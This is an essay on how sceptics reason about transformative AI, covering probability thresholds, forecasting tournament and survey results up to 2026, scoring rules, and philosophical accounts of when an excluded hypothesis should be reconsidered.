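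A sceptic who reads a series of detailed stories about AI, and rightly dismisses each as too specific to be likely, may gradually come to feel that they have dismissed transformative AI, when they have dismissed only those stories. This is the same mistake as listing a catastrophe separately for each week in which it could happen and then ignoring it because each entry is unlikely, though nobody would do that deliberately.

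### Attempts to repair the threshold

The obvious fix is to add the variants' probabilities together before applying the threshold, but that requires a rule for which variants to group. In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview, Kosonen considers grouping outcomes that are equally good. This may not help, because every extra second before a catastrophe could add a little value to the world, in which case no two catastrophes would be equally good.

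Tail discounting works better. A person ranks all the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only those at each end, up to a total probability equal to the threshold. The 10,000 catastrophes would be ranked together near the bottom with a total probability of 1 in 100, so a threshold of 1 in 100,000 would cut off at most a thousandth of them. The rule can even keep an outcome that is less likely than the threshold. Suppose extinction has a probability of 1 in a million, and some future worse than extinction has a probability of 1 in 10,000. At the bottom of the ranking, the rule would then cut off only part of the worse future and would keep extinction.

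But people who follow this rule can end up paying for something they could have had for free. Kosonen illustrates this with lottery tickets while discussing a closely related rule; the figures here are invented. You hold ticket B, which pays $1 million if at least five of your numbers come up, a chance of 1 in 50,000. Ticket A pays $10 billion if all seven come up, a chance of 1 in 50 million. If you ignore chances below 1 in 100,000, B is worth $20 to you today and A is worth nothing. But if at least five numbers come up, the chance of all seven will be 1 in 1,000, and you will gladly swap B for A. Today that swap looks like a mistake, so you pay $5 to make sure nobody offers it, even though you could have kept B for free by turning the offer down.

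Thresholds also cause trouble when many people apply them separately. In another of Kosonen's examples, an asteroid is heading for the Earth and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it. If there are a million systems, each with an independent 1 in 200,000 chance, firing them all would succeed more than 99% of the time. But if every operator ignores chances below 1 in 100,000, they will all save the cost of firing and none will fire. Kosonen argues that any rule that fixes this, by requiring people to consider what they can achieve together, would also require them to consider joint efforts to prevent extinction.

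The operators accept that the asteroid is coming and ignore only their own chance of making a difference. Similarly, someone might give transformative AI a credence of 50% but do nothing about it because they think one person's efforts won't matter.

Martin Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, sorts risks by how abnormal they would be instead of using a probability threshold. This may appeal to a sceptic who has no number to offer, but it has the same problem as a rule that excludes anything unprecedented, since transformative AI would be abnormal whether or not it was coming.

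### What a threshold requires

A person can apply any of the probability thresholds only if they already have a credence in the hypothesis, or at least an upper limit on it. Someone who says that transformative AI is too unlikely to bother with has therefore judged how likely it is, even if a threshold then excuses them from acting on that judgement.

People who ignore a small probability still have a credence in the hypothesis, so strong enough evidence can raise it to the point where they would act on it. A person who had excluded the hypothesis would have no credence to raise. Ignoring a small probability is a way of deciding how to act on a low credence, so it doesn't justify having no credence at all.

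### Whether stakes can change what to believe

High stakes are a reason to think about a hypothesis because, in the cost-benefit test for considering one, they increase the possible gain and so lower the probability at which the effort is worthwhile. It is much harder to see how they could make the hypothesis more likely. Someone who hangs a valuable painting at home has more reason to buy a better smoke alarm, but the painting doesn't make a fire more likely.

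Kosonen holds that probabilities should respond only to evidence and other reasons bearing on the truth, but notes that this is controversial. Some philosophers think the stakes can affect whether a person knows something. Sarah's case shows the appeal of this view, since she took the almond butter for granted with her friend but not with her allergic nephew. But the stakes changed which possibilities she had to consider, while the chance of peanut butter was presumably the same both times.

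Claims about the stakes can still affect credence indirectly, as evidence about the people who make them. A mugger who raises an offer from a thousand happy days to a quadrillion becomes less believable. The AI researcher who replied to Chappell made a milder complaint, that AI companies have a financial reason to say AGI is close whatever they believe. This is a reason to give the companies' statements less weight, but it doesn't count against evidence from anyone else.

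The same separation protects sceptics from the common pressure to raise their credence when the stakes are high. If a sceptic learns that transformative AI would matter a hundred times more than they had supposed, they should be willing to investigate it at a hundredth of the probability they previously required. If they find no new evidence, their credence should not change.

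## How forecasts that gave AI progress little or no chance have turned out

For several years, forecasters have estimated the probability of particular AI achievements, and enough deadlines have passed to check some of the low estimates. The largest check comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and skilled forecasters disagreed widely about the risk of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists in a subject such as AI, climate or pandemics, or superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments. Of the 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025.

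Four of these concerned tests of AI. MATH contains problems from mathematics competitions, MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text. The fourth test was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, at which AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

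| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more on every test. But neither group had excluded these outcomes. An event with a probability of 2.3% should happen about once in 43 tries, so one such miss proves little. Four misses in the same direction are more worrying, though less so than four unrelated misses would be, because the rapid improvement of large language models caused all four.

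The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four tests gives about 65. If the tests were independent, someone who trusted both groups equally in 2022 should now favour the experts by about 65 to 1 on questions of this sort. If the four results amount to a single surprise, the ratio should be only between 2 and 4.

AI experts have not always predicted progress more accurately than professional forecasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, began in 2021, in which professional forecasters underestimated how fast scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks would rise. In his next contest, for 2023, they underestimated progress again, and AI experts underestimated it even more.

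### Where expecting little change paid off

The tournament's forecasters expected too much progress in green technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, so they were more accurate about green technology but less accurate about AI. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

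Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This supports expecting nothing dramatic by default, at least on typical questions. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the forecasters' failure partly to the many questions about unlikely events, which then didn't happen.

We also can't tell from the scores who is right about extinction. Participants' accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risks, so someone who failed to predict the Olympiad result could still be more accurate about the next 75 years. A question closer to transformative AI, which resolves in 2030, is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

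### Scoring a forecast of zero

Suppose another forecaster had given the Olympiad result no chance. The scoring rule determines how much worse that forecast would score than one of 2.3%. The squared-error rule, also called the Brier score, penalizes a forecast of p by (1 − p)² if the event happens and by p² if it doesn't. The logarithmic rule penalizes it by −ln p if the event happens and by −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't.

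| Forecast | Squared error if it happens | Squared error if it doesn't | Logarithmic penalty if it happens | Logarithmic penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite | 0 |
| 2.3% | 0.95 | 0.0005 | 3.8 | 0.02 |
| 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.007 | 2.5 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Squared error barely distinguishes a forecast of zero from one of 2.3%. If exactly one of 43 questions like the Olympiad one comes true, a forecaster who says 2.3% every time, the best single figure to give, gets a total squared error of 0.98, while one who says zero every time gets 1. Zero would even score better if fewer than about 1 in 87 such events happened, because it beats a forecast of p whenever the events happen less than half as often as p implies. Under the logarithmic rule, the first forecaster's total is 4.7 and the second's is infinite, and it stays infinite however many later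 forecasts are right.

The better scoring rule depends on what people use the forecasts for. Squared error suits someone who makes many small decisions and can absorb an occasional bad one. The logarithmic rule suits a gambler who divides all their money among the possible outcomes in proportion to their credences. If they put nothing on an outcome and it happens, they lose everything. Someone who puts their whole pension into assets that transformative AI would make worthless takes a similar risk.

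Exclusion is harder to score than a forecast of zero or 2.3%, because the forecaster gives no number. If the organisers skip unanswered questions, exclusion carries no penalty. If they treat a missing answer as zero, the penalty is either slightly larger than for a forecast of 2.3% or infinite, depending on the scoring rule. A forecaster who labels everything "assuming no transformative AI" can never lose points when it arrives, because those forecasts become void, but their readers are left without a forecast when one would have been most useful.

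### What economists say when someone asks them

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Each respondent divided 100% among three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or even days.

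On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% probability, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%. They also forecast economic growth, both overall and if the rapid scenario came true. The table shows their median forecasts of annual growth in the United States.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
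| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists included rapid AI progress in their overall growth forecasts, but it makes little difference to the result. If growth to 2030 would be 3.3% with rapid progress and 2.37% without it, a 14% chance of rapid progress gives an average of 2.5%, only 0.13 percentage points more than if the scenario were dropped. Because growth had lately averaged 2.4%, a reader who saw only the overall forecasts might think economists had left rapid progress out.

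A forecaster whose median is near trend can still have a substantial credence in transformation. Someone who gives a 90% probability to growth of 2.5% and a 10% probability to growth of 30% has a median forecast of 2.5% but an average forecast of 5.25%.

The economists' caution was mostly about what capable AI would do to the economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the survey, lists their reasons: electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, power stations and data centres take years to build, and populations are ageing. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the economic effects of capable AI explained more of the difference between the experts' long-run views than disagreement about how fast AI would improve. So an economist can accept that machines may soon outperform people at most tasks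 and still doubt that AI will be transformative. Growth of 3.5% would be high for the United States, but its economy grew at that rate over the decade from 1992 to 2001.

Economic growth may also not reflect every part of a transformation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* lists a ten-year jump in life expectancy among the possible benefits of rapid progress. That would change most people's lives whatever its effect on output.

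A survey of this kind can't show whether economists had excluded the rapid scenario from consideration, because even those who had never thought about it had to read a description and assign it a probability. Their answers don't show whether they held that credence before the survey. The format may also have influenced the answers. If people start by dividing 100% equally among the options, as Fox and Clemen suggest, they start at 33% for each scenario here, and some may have adjusted too little from there. A quarter of the economists nevertheless gave the rapid scenario 7% or less.

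The researchers paid economists $100 an hour for a questionnaire that took eight hours on average, which removed a busy person's main reason for leaving the hypothesis out. Of the 4,866 experts they contacted, 147 completed the survey. Some of the others may have declined because they thought the subject wasn't worth their time. The researchers adjusted the economists' results for experience and continent, but that can't account for the opinions of people who declined for this reason.

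A better test would begin with an open question, such as what might make growth in 2040 very different from today's, and record whether forecasters mentioned AI before the researchers did. Those who didn't mention it could have given it a low probability, forgotten it or excluded it, so the researchers would have to ask follow-up questions.

### Panels that return to the same questions

Repeated surveys at least show how people's forecasts change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey that collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. In mid-2025 the experts gave a 32% chance that AI would matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium", such as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution. That threshold is close to the usual definition of transformative AI.

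The panel answered the question again in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a figure for 2040 of 35% for the experts and 31.5% for the superforecasters. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact about twice as much as the experts did. Few of the panelists now treat transformation by 2040 as too remote to consider.

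Forecasters may still be underestimating the pace of AI progress. Experts in the survey predicted the length of programming task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was more than four-fifths of the increase the experts expected by the end of the year. The same experts gave an 80% chance of AGI by 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it comes by then.

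People who expect rapid progress have also had a mixed record. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, reviewed forecasts that 421 people made for 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than humans by 2030.

| Question | When they forecast | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (human expert baseline = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
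| Fixing faults in real software | 55–72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 2–24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

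The forecasters predicted most of the test results well, overestimated one and badly underestimated revenue. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so, as in the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy did not favor one long-run view.

### The mathematics results of 2026

In August and September 2025, the expert panel estimated how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by certain dates. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered prizes for these seven problems since 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by then. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The most sceptical tenth of the experts gave at most 10% by 2040.

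It took little more than a year. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's Claude models. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets computers check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on the proof and found every step valid.

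A forecast of 10% for an event that happens receives a logarithmic penalty of 2.3, which is bad but not severe. The reasons for the low forecasts turned out worse than the forecasts themselves. Some panellists thought that these problems needed conceptual creativity beyond the existing kind of AI. One quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about them. Others relied on the base rate of one solution in 25 years. Some also noted that two years must pass before the institute awards a prize, so part of their doubt concerned the rules rather than AI.

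AI's success with the Riemann hypothesis followed results on 372 open problems, which OpenAI had published in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model 4,000 problems and described 63% of the 372 as fully solved. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. In *A beginning for mathematics* (September 2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt wrote that three years earlier AI systems could not reliably add two numbers. A forecaster who judged AI by its abilities in 2023 would have had little reason to list these results among the possibilities for 2026.

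### Forecasts of rapid progress that failed

Optimists have made errors at least as large. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. Japan's government began a ten-year project in 1982 to build computers that could reason and converse, but the project fell well short of its goals. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's systems, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five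 years, or perhaps ten, but radiologists were still in demand in 2021.

The scoring rules penalise these errors in the same way as the sceptics' errors. If Simon's unqualified prediction meant a probability of 98%, it received a squared error of 0.96 and a logarithmic penalty of 3.9, almost the same scores as the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad. Good was more careful, writing in 1965 that a machine far more intelligent than any person was "more probable than not" by the end of the century. If he meant 60%, his squared error was 0.36.

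Even forecasts for the coming year often fail. The State of AI Report, an annual review, made 69 checkable predictions between 2018 and 2025. By its own grading, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 did not.

This history supports a low credence in any confident prediction of machines that can do everything, but it doesn't establish how low that credence should be. The student's rule of ignoring predictions of upheaval was worthwhile only if fewer than 1 in 250 of them came true. Suppose people have made 50 serious predictions of human-level AI whose dates have passed, and all 50 failed. Even if 5% of such predictions came true, 50 failures in a row would happen about 8% of the time. The forecasters also borrowed from one another, so their 50 predictions provide less evidence than 50 independent trials would.

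A sceptic who said "not in the next 20 years" in 1960, 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000 would have been right each time. That record would be the same whether transformative AI arrives in 2035 or never arrives.

### From benchmarks to transformative AI

Test results can undermine a particular reason for dismissing transformative AI. Bouchard argued that LLMs did well on tests that software could grade but coped badly with novelty and paid work. The Riemann proof is consistent with the claim about tests, since a computer can check a proof in Lean. It is strong evidence against the claim about novelty, because mathematicians had been looking for such a proof since 1859, but it is not evidence either way about paid work.

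Benchmark results are a much weaker guide to how AI will perform outside the test than on it. Epoch AI notes that the machine-learning research tasks in its review are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves many tasks at once and millions of lines of code. Superforecasters have raised a related doubt about ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with human forecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that their median date for an AI win was 2028, earlier than the experts' or the public's. Yet many of them thought a win would mean little. They argued that many of the questions favour whoever has the most data, and that with new systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually win by luck.

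Mathematics is less connected to the economy than most tests of AI are. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, though he expects people to find uses for some of the ideas once they understand them. The revenue figures are a more direct measure of economic effects, and they grew faster than even enthusiasts expected, but $30 billion a year is about a thousandth of the American economy.

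The more closely someone thinks the mathematics results are connected to transformative AI, the more those results should raise their credence in it. Suppose they think AI had a 30% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2027 if transformative AI is coming within ten years, and an 8% chance if it isn't. News of a solution then raises a credence of 10% to 29%, and one of 1% to about 4%. If they think that proving theorems has nothing to do with running laboratories, factories and offices, the two chances are equal and their credence doesn't change. Someone who had excluded the hypothesis must first decide whether such a surprise is reason enough to reconsider it.

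## What should bring an excluded hypothesis back

Conditionalisation moves credence among the hypotheses already on a person's list, so it can't add one they have left off. Anyone who changes their credences in some other way is "out of the Bayesian jurisdiction" (Dormandy 2012, in *Rationality*), and standard theory gives them no advice. Putting an excluded hypothesis back on the list therefore needs its own rule, which has to specify what observation or event requires the person to reconsider.

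### When the current list fails

A person might consider hypotheses outside their list when every hypothesis on it has predicted badly. The economist Pietro Ortoleva formalized this idea in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (2012). His 2010 working paper gives the example of an investor who knows of several economic models but uses only the one she thinks most likely to be right. When a financial crisis occurs that was almost impossible according to her model, she goes back to the full set of models and chooses again, rather than adjusting her current model's predictions.

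Let w(m) be the weight she gives to a model m, m(A) the probability that m assigns to some news A, and ε her threshold. She starts with the model that has the greatest weight, and reacts to news as follows:

1. If her model gave A a probability above ε, she keeps it and conditionalises on A.
2. If her model gave A a probability of ε or less, she switches to the model with the highest value of w(m) × m(A), and conditionalises that model on A.

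When ε is zero, she follows Bayes' rule whenever it applies, but she can also respond to events she had assigned zero probability.

The unused models resemble excluded hypotheses. Ortoleva calls them "conceivable" and suggests that a person might leave them unused because working out what each one predicts takes effort, or because complicated theories can overfit past data.

The four AI results from the 2022 forecasting tournament illustrate the rule. If the results are treated as independent, the superforecasters' probabilities for them multiply to about 3 in 100,000, and the experts' to about 2 in 1,000. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, a forecaster who had adopted the superforecasters' view would have to choose again, but one who had adopted the experts' view would not. Suppose the first forecaster had set aside a third view, on which AI progress would be very rapid. The weights and the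 10% in this table are invented.

| View of AI progress | Weight | Chance it gave the four results | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' | 70% | 3 in 100,000 | 0.00002 |
| Experts' | 29% | 2 in 1,000 | 0.0006 |
| Very rapid (unused) | 1% | 10% | 0.001 |

The forecaster switches to very rapid progress and uses only that view from then on. A Bayesian who had kept all three views would give it a probability of about 62%. The choice also depends on the weights. If the forecaster had given very rapid progress 0.5% instead of 1%, they would have switched to the experts' view.

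This is only an illustration, since the same improvement in large language models lay behind all four results. If the least likely result had guaranteed the others, the chance of all four would have been the chance of that one result, which the superforecasters put at 2.3%. So the figure to compare with the threshold could be anywhere from 0.003% to 2.3%. A forecaster with a threshold of 1% can't tell whether to choose again without deciding how closely the results were connected.

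A forecaster also has to choose the events, and the period over which to combine them, before seeing the results. None of the superforecasters' four probabilities is below 1%, so a forecaster who applied that threshold to each result as it came in would never reconsider, even though the combined probability of all four might be far below it. And any event looks improbable if described in enough detail. The exact order of 20 coin tosses has a chance of about 1 in a million, but that is no reason to doubt the coin.

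Switching models breaks Bayes' rule, which exposes a forecaster to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, proves that the losses are small if the switches are rare. Suppose a forecaster gives a surprising event a 1% chance, and transformative AI a 10% chance if that event happens, but the event would actually make them switch to a model that gives transformative AI a 90% chance. A bookmaker could buy a $100 ticket on transformative AI from them for $10, with the sale cancelled if the event doesn't happen, and sell it back for $90 if it does. The bookmaker could also sell them, for 80 cents, a fair bet that pays $80 if the event happens. The forecaster then loses 80 cents whether or not the event happens, which is small compared with the benefit of being able to drop a bad model.

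*Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) shows that some departures from Bayes' rule can do better than following it when every model a person considers is wrong. But people may depart too far from the rule. In the experiments in *Weighting Models* (Aina and Schneider, 2025), participants most often responded to competing models by giving full weight to the one that best fitted the data, and they often became more certain whatever the data showed.

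A sceptic who has no probability estimate for rapid transformative AI can't carry out the second step of Ortoleva's rule, because that step needs a weight for the excluded hypothesis. They can still apply the threshold, since it concerns only the hypotheses they use. So they can use the rule to tell that their list of hypotheses needs revising, but not to decide which hypothesis to add.

### Jaynes's dead hypotheses

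The physicist Edwin Jaynes described what it takes for one particular neglected hypothesis to matter again. In *Elementary Hypothesis Testing*, a chapter of his textbook on probability, an inspector has a batch of widgets in which either a sixth or a third are faulty. The inspector also allows a one-in-a-million chance that the machine has gone completely wrong and 99% are faulty. Suppose that every widget the inspector tests turns out to be faulty. The probabilities then change like this:

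| Faulty widgets in a row | A sixth are faulty | A third are faulty | 99% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 23.8% | 76.0% | 0.2% |
| 7 | 7.1% | 90.9% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 62.6% | 36.8% |
| 11 | 0.2% | 36.4% | 63.5% |

Jaynes calls the third hypothesis dead at the start because it has no noticeable effect on the calculation at that point. He compares it to a fire extinguisher that people ignore until they need it. If the inspector had left it out, 50 faulty widgets in a row would have made it look almost certain that a third of the batch was faulty, which no sensible person would believe.

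A hypothesis that starts at one in a million reaches even odds when the evidence favours it over its rivals by a million to one. If each year's AI news were ten times as likely with rapid transformative AI on the way as without it, that would take six years. If the news were only twice as likely, it would take 20 years. The tournament results favoured the experts over the superforecasters by at most about 65 to 1. Even if they had favoured rapid transformative AI that strongly, a credence of one in a million would have risen only to about 1 in 15,000. A sceptic could therefore accept that their forecasts had failed badly and still have little reason to adopt this hypothesis instead.

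The column for "a third are faulty" shows that this hypothesis gains most from the first few surprises and then collapses. Jaynes notes that an inspector who stopped after six widgets might accept it and never see the later evidence against it. A forecaster could make the same mistake. Someone who expected slow AI progress will probably respond to the first surprises by expecting moderate progress, and may not go on to consider other hypotheses.

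Jaynes also applied this reasoning to reports of extrasensory perception. People who find fraud more believable than telepathy will mainly suspect fraud when they hear an astonishing report. AI companies have a motive to exaggerate, so a sceptic can reasonably suspect exaggeration when one makes a dramatic announcement. Critics were right to doubt the 43 new materials claimed for the automated laboratory. Exaggeration can't explain a result that outsiders can check for themselves, such as a proof in which a computer verifies every step, so such a result is a much better trigger for reconsidering a hypothesis than a press release.

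The inspector never excluded the third hypothesis, because it had a probability all along. But a sceptic can still use part of the inspector's method by writing down what rapid transformative AI would lead them to expect, setting the note aside, and returning to it when the hypotheses they normally use have failed.

### Mere mention

A much looser standard would readmit a hypothesis as soon as someone brought it up. The philosopher David Lewis proposed a similar rule in *Elusive Knowledge* (1996), though as part of an account of the word "know". In his view, a person knows a claim if their evidence eliminates every possibility in which the claim is false, except those that the people discussing it are properly ignoring. His rule of attention adds that people who are attending to a possibility are not ignoring it, however far-fetched it is. By this standard, titotal could no longer ignore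 rapid transformative AI after reading Byrnes's first reply.

If a mention were enough to bring back an excluded hypothesis, excluding it would be useless. People exclude hypotheses to save time, and anyone could make them spend that time by bringing the hypothesis up. A mention is also hardly evidence, because people mention a far-fetched hypothesis about as often when it is false as when it is true. It can be evidence if the speaker knows something relevant, but then the speaker's knowledge is the reason to reconsider the hypothesis.

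Lewis did allow that a possibility raised in conversation can drop out again. Suppose someone suggests that the butler is a suspect because of his criminal record, then remembers that the record belonged to the previous butler. Everyone would prefer to forget the suggestion, so they talk as if they were ignoring it, and soon they really do ignore it. He also pointed out that what matters to a jury is how strongly to believe in the defendant's guilt, not whether the jurors can be said to know it.

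On his account, someone who merely ignores a possibility can't claim to know that it is false, because making the claim means attending to it. Sceptics should accept this consequence. They can leave transformative AI out of their pension plans, but if a friend asks whether it will arrive by 2035, saying that they ignore the possibility doesn't answer the question.

Lewis's rule of belief would be a better trigger. It forbids people from ignoring a possibility that they believe, or ought to believe, strongly enough, and the threshold is lower when a mistake would be disastrous. In his example, a jury can ignore the possibility that a well-trained dog fired the fatal shot, unless the victim's mortal enemy was the world's greatest dog-trainer. The enemy's skill makes the story slightly more credible, while merely mentioning the dog does not.

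Lewis also allowed people to ignore what everyone around them ignores. Professional forecasters can't ignore transformative AI on those grounds in 2026, because panels of their colleagues regularly estimate its probability.

### Levi on reopening settled questions

Isaac Levi thought people need no justification for what they already take for granted, only for changing it. In *The Fixation of Belief and Its Undoing* (1991), he described two good reasons to give up a full belief. One is that an observation has contradicted it, and the person must then give up the belief, the observation or both. The other is that a rival theory would explain so much if true that it deserves a fair hearing, even from someone certain it is false. The person then investigates without assuming either view.

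A sceptic who applied the first reason directly to the belief that transformative AI won't arrive by 2045 would reconsider too late, because only its arrival can strictly contradict that belief. They should instead look for contradictions of the beliefs that support the exclusion. Bouchard supported a very low estimate partly by arguing that LLMs cope badly with novelty, and AI's recent results in mathematics count heavily against that. Someone who had excluded AGI for the same reason would have to reopen the question or show that their other reasons were enough. No comparable evidence has contradicted titotal's belief that AI can't go from a minor role in research to automating it within a few years.

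Levi's second reason requires more than a mention of the rival theory but less than evidence that it is true. Byrnes's theory might qualify. He argues that human abilities in rocketry, biology and quantum mechanics all came from the same fairly simple change to the brains of our ape ancestors, since there was too little time for many complicated changes to evolve and our ancestors were never selected for skill in quantum mechanics. If so, a small change to a computer program might also produce many abilities at once. The theory would explain a good deal about human intelligence, so even a confident sceptic has some reason to hear it out. But Levi gave no measure of how much a theory must explain, and a theory's supporters and critics will often disagree about that.

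### Etzioni's canaries

People can avoid some of these arguments by naming triggers in advance. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, did so in a magazine article in February 2020. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a reply on the discussion site LessWrong, reprints the article with a critic's objections. Etzioni wanted warning signs that would work like canaries in a coal mine, whose collapse told miners to leave. He named four:

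| Canary | What Etzioni required | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Formulating learning problems | A machine chooses what to learn, gathers the data and uses feedback, as a learner driver does | Partly met |
| Self-driving cars | Driving at a human level, including in unusual situations | Met in some places at most |
| AI doctors | Interviewing patients, weighing complications and consulting colleagues across a wide range of cases | Partly met |
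| Conversation | A substantive dialogue on a rich topic | Met |

Chatbots have clearly met the condition for conversation. To show how far AI was from meeting it, Etzioni told Amazon's voice assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and Alexa couldn't help. He had adapted the sentence from the Winograd schemas, a test in which a machine must work out what a word such as "it" refers to. By Byrnes's account, AI systems passed that test in 2019, the year before Etzioni's article came out, but Etzioni had tried the puzzle on a household product instead of the best research systems.

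The evidence on Etzioni's other three canaries is mixed. Waymo's taxis carry passengers without a driver in parts of several American cities, but not everywhere a person could drive. AI systems can question simulated patients, order tests and suggest diagnoses, but that is only part of a doctor's work. AI agents can carry out many research tasks that people give them, but Etzioni's canary was machines that set their own tasks.

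Etzioni wrote about what to do "if and when a canary 'collapses'", so one collapse should be enough, and by his wording the time to prepare has come. He expected "ample time" to prepare. The critic replied that AI able to do everything a doctor does would already be close to human-level AI, so there might be little time left. The problem is worse for transformative AI than for superintelligence, which was Etzioni's subject. Machines that could drive anywhere and replace doctors would already be changing the economy, so these canaries might collapse only once the transformation was under way.

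Etzioni chose his canaries by intuition. *Artificial Canaries* suggests a more systematic method, in which experts name milestones and map how each depends on the others. A milestone that leads to many others would make a good early warning. The method is a prototype, and it still relies on experts who may not know about the research that matters.

### titotal's conference

titotal also named a sign in advance, though not as a formal trigger. Before AI could replace researchers, titotal wrote in 2025, a computational physics conference would show less capable AI working with people and greatly speeding up their research, "including the very hard parts".

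In 2025 AI's help was more modest. Most people in titotal's office used chatbots, but almost entirely for simple coding, and saving time on this would not be the sign titotal described. If AI let a scientist do 45 hours' work in 38, for example, they could do at most about 18% more in the same time. That would fit titotal's forecast of a productivity tool better than it would fit a great acceleration.

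Mathematics fits a great acceleration much better. AI has solved very hard problems there, including some that people had worked on for generations. This could be the kind of early sign that titotal asked for, in a neighbouring field. A sceptic could object that titotal was writing about computational physics, where researchers have to check their results against real materials. Either reading is possible, because titotal didn't say how large a speed-up would count or whether other subjects mattered.

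### Signs that come too late or go unnoticed

Byrnes doubts that the signs will come early enough. AI passed professional exams less than ten years after it passed an eighth-grade science test, though someone in 2000 might reasonably have expected the gap to be at least that long. He thinks an obscure method that barely works could surpass people perhaps two years after outsiders first hear of it.

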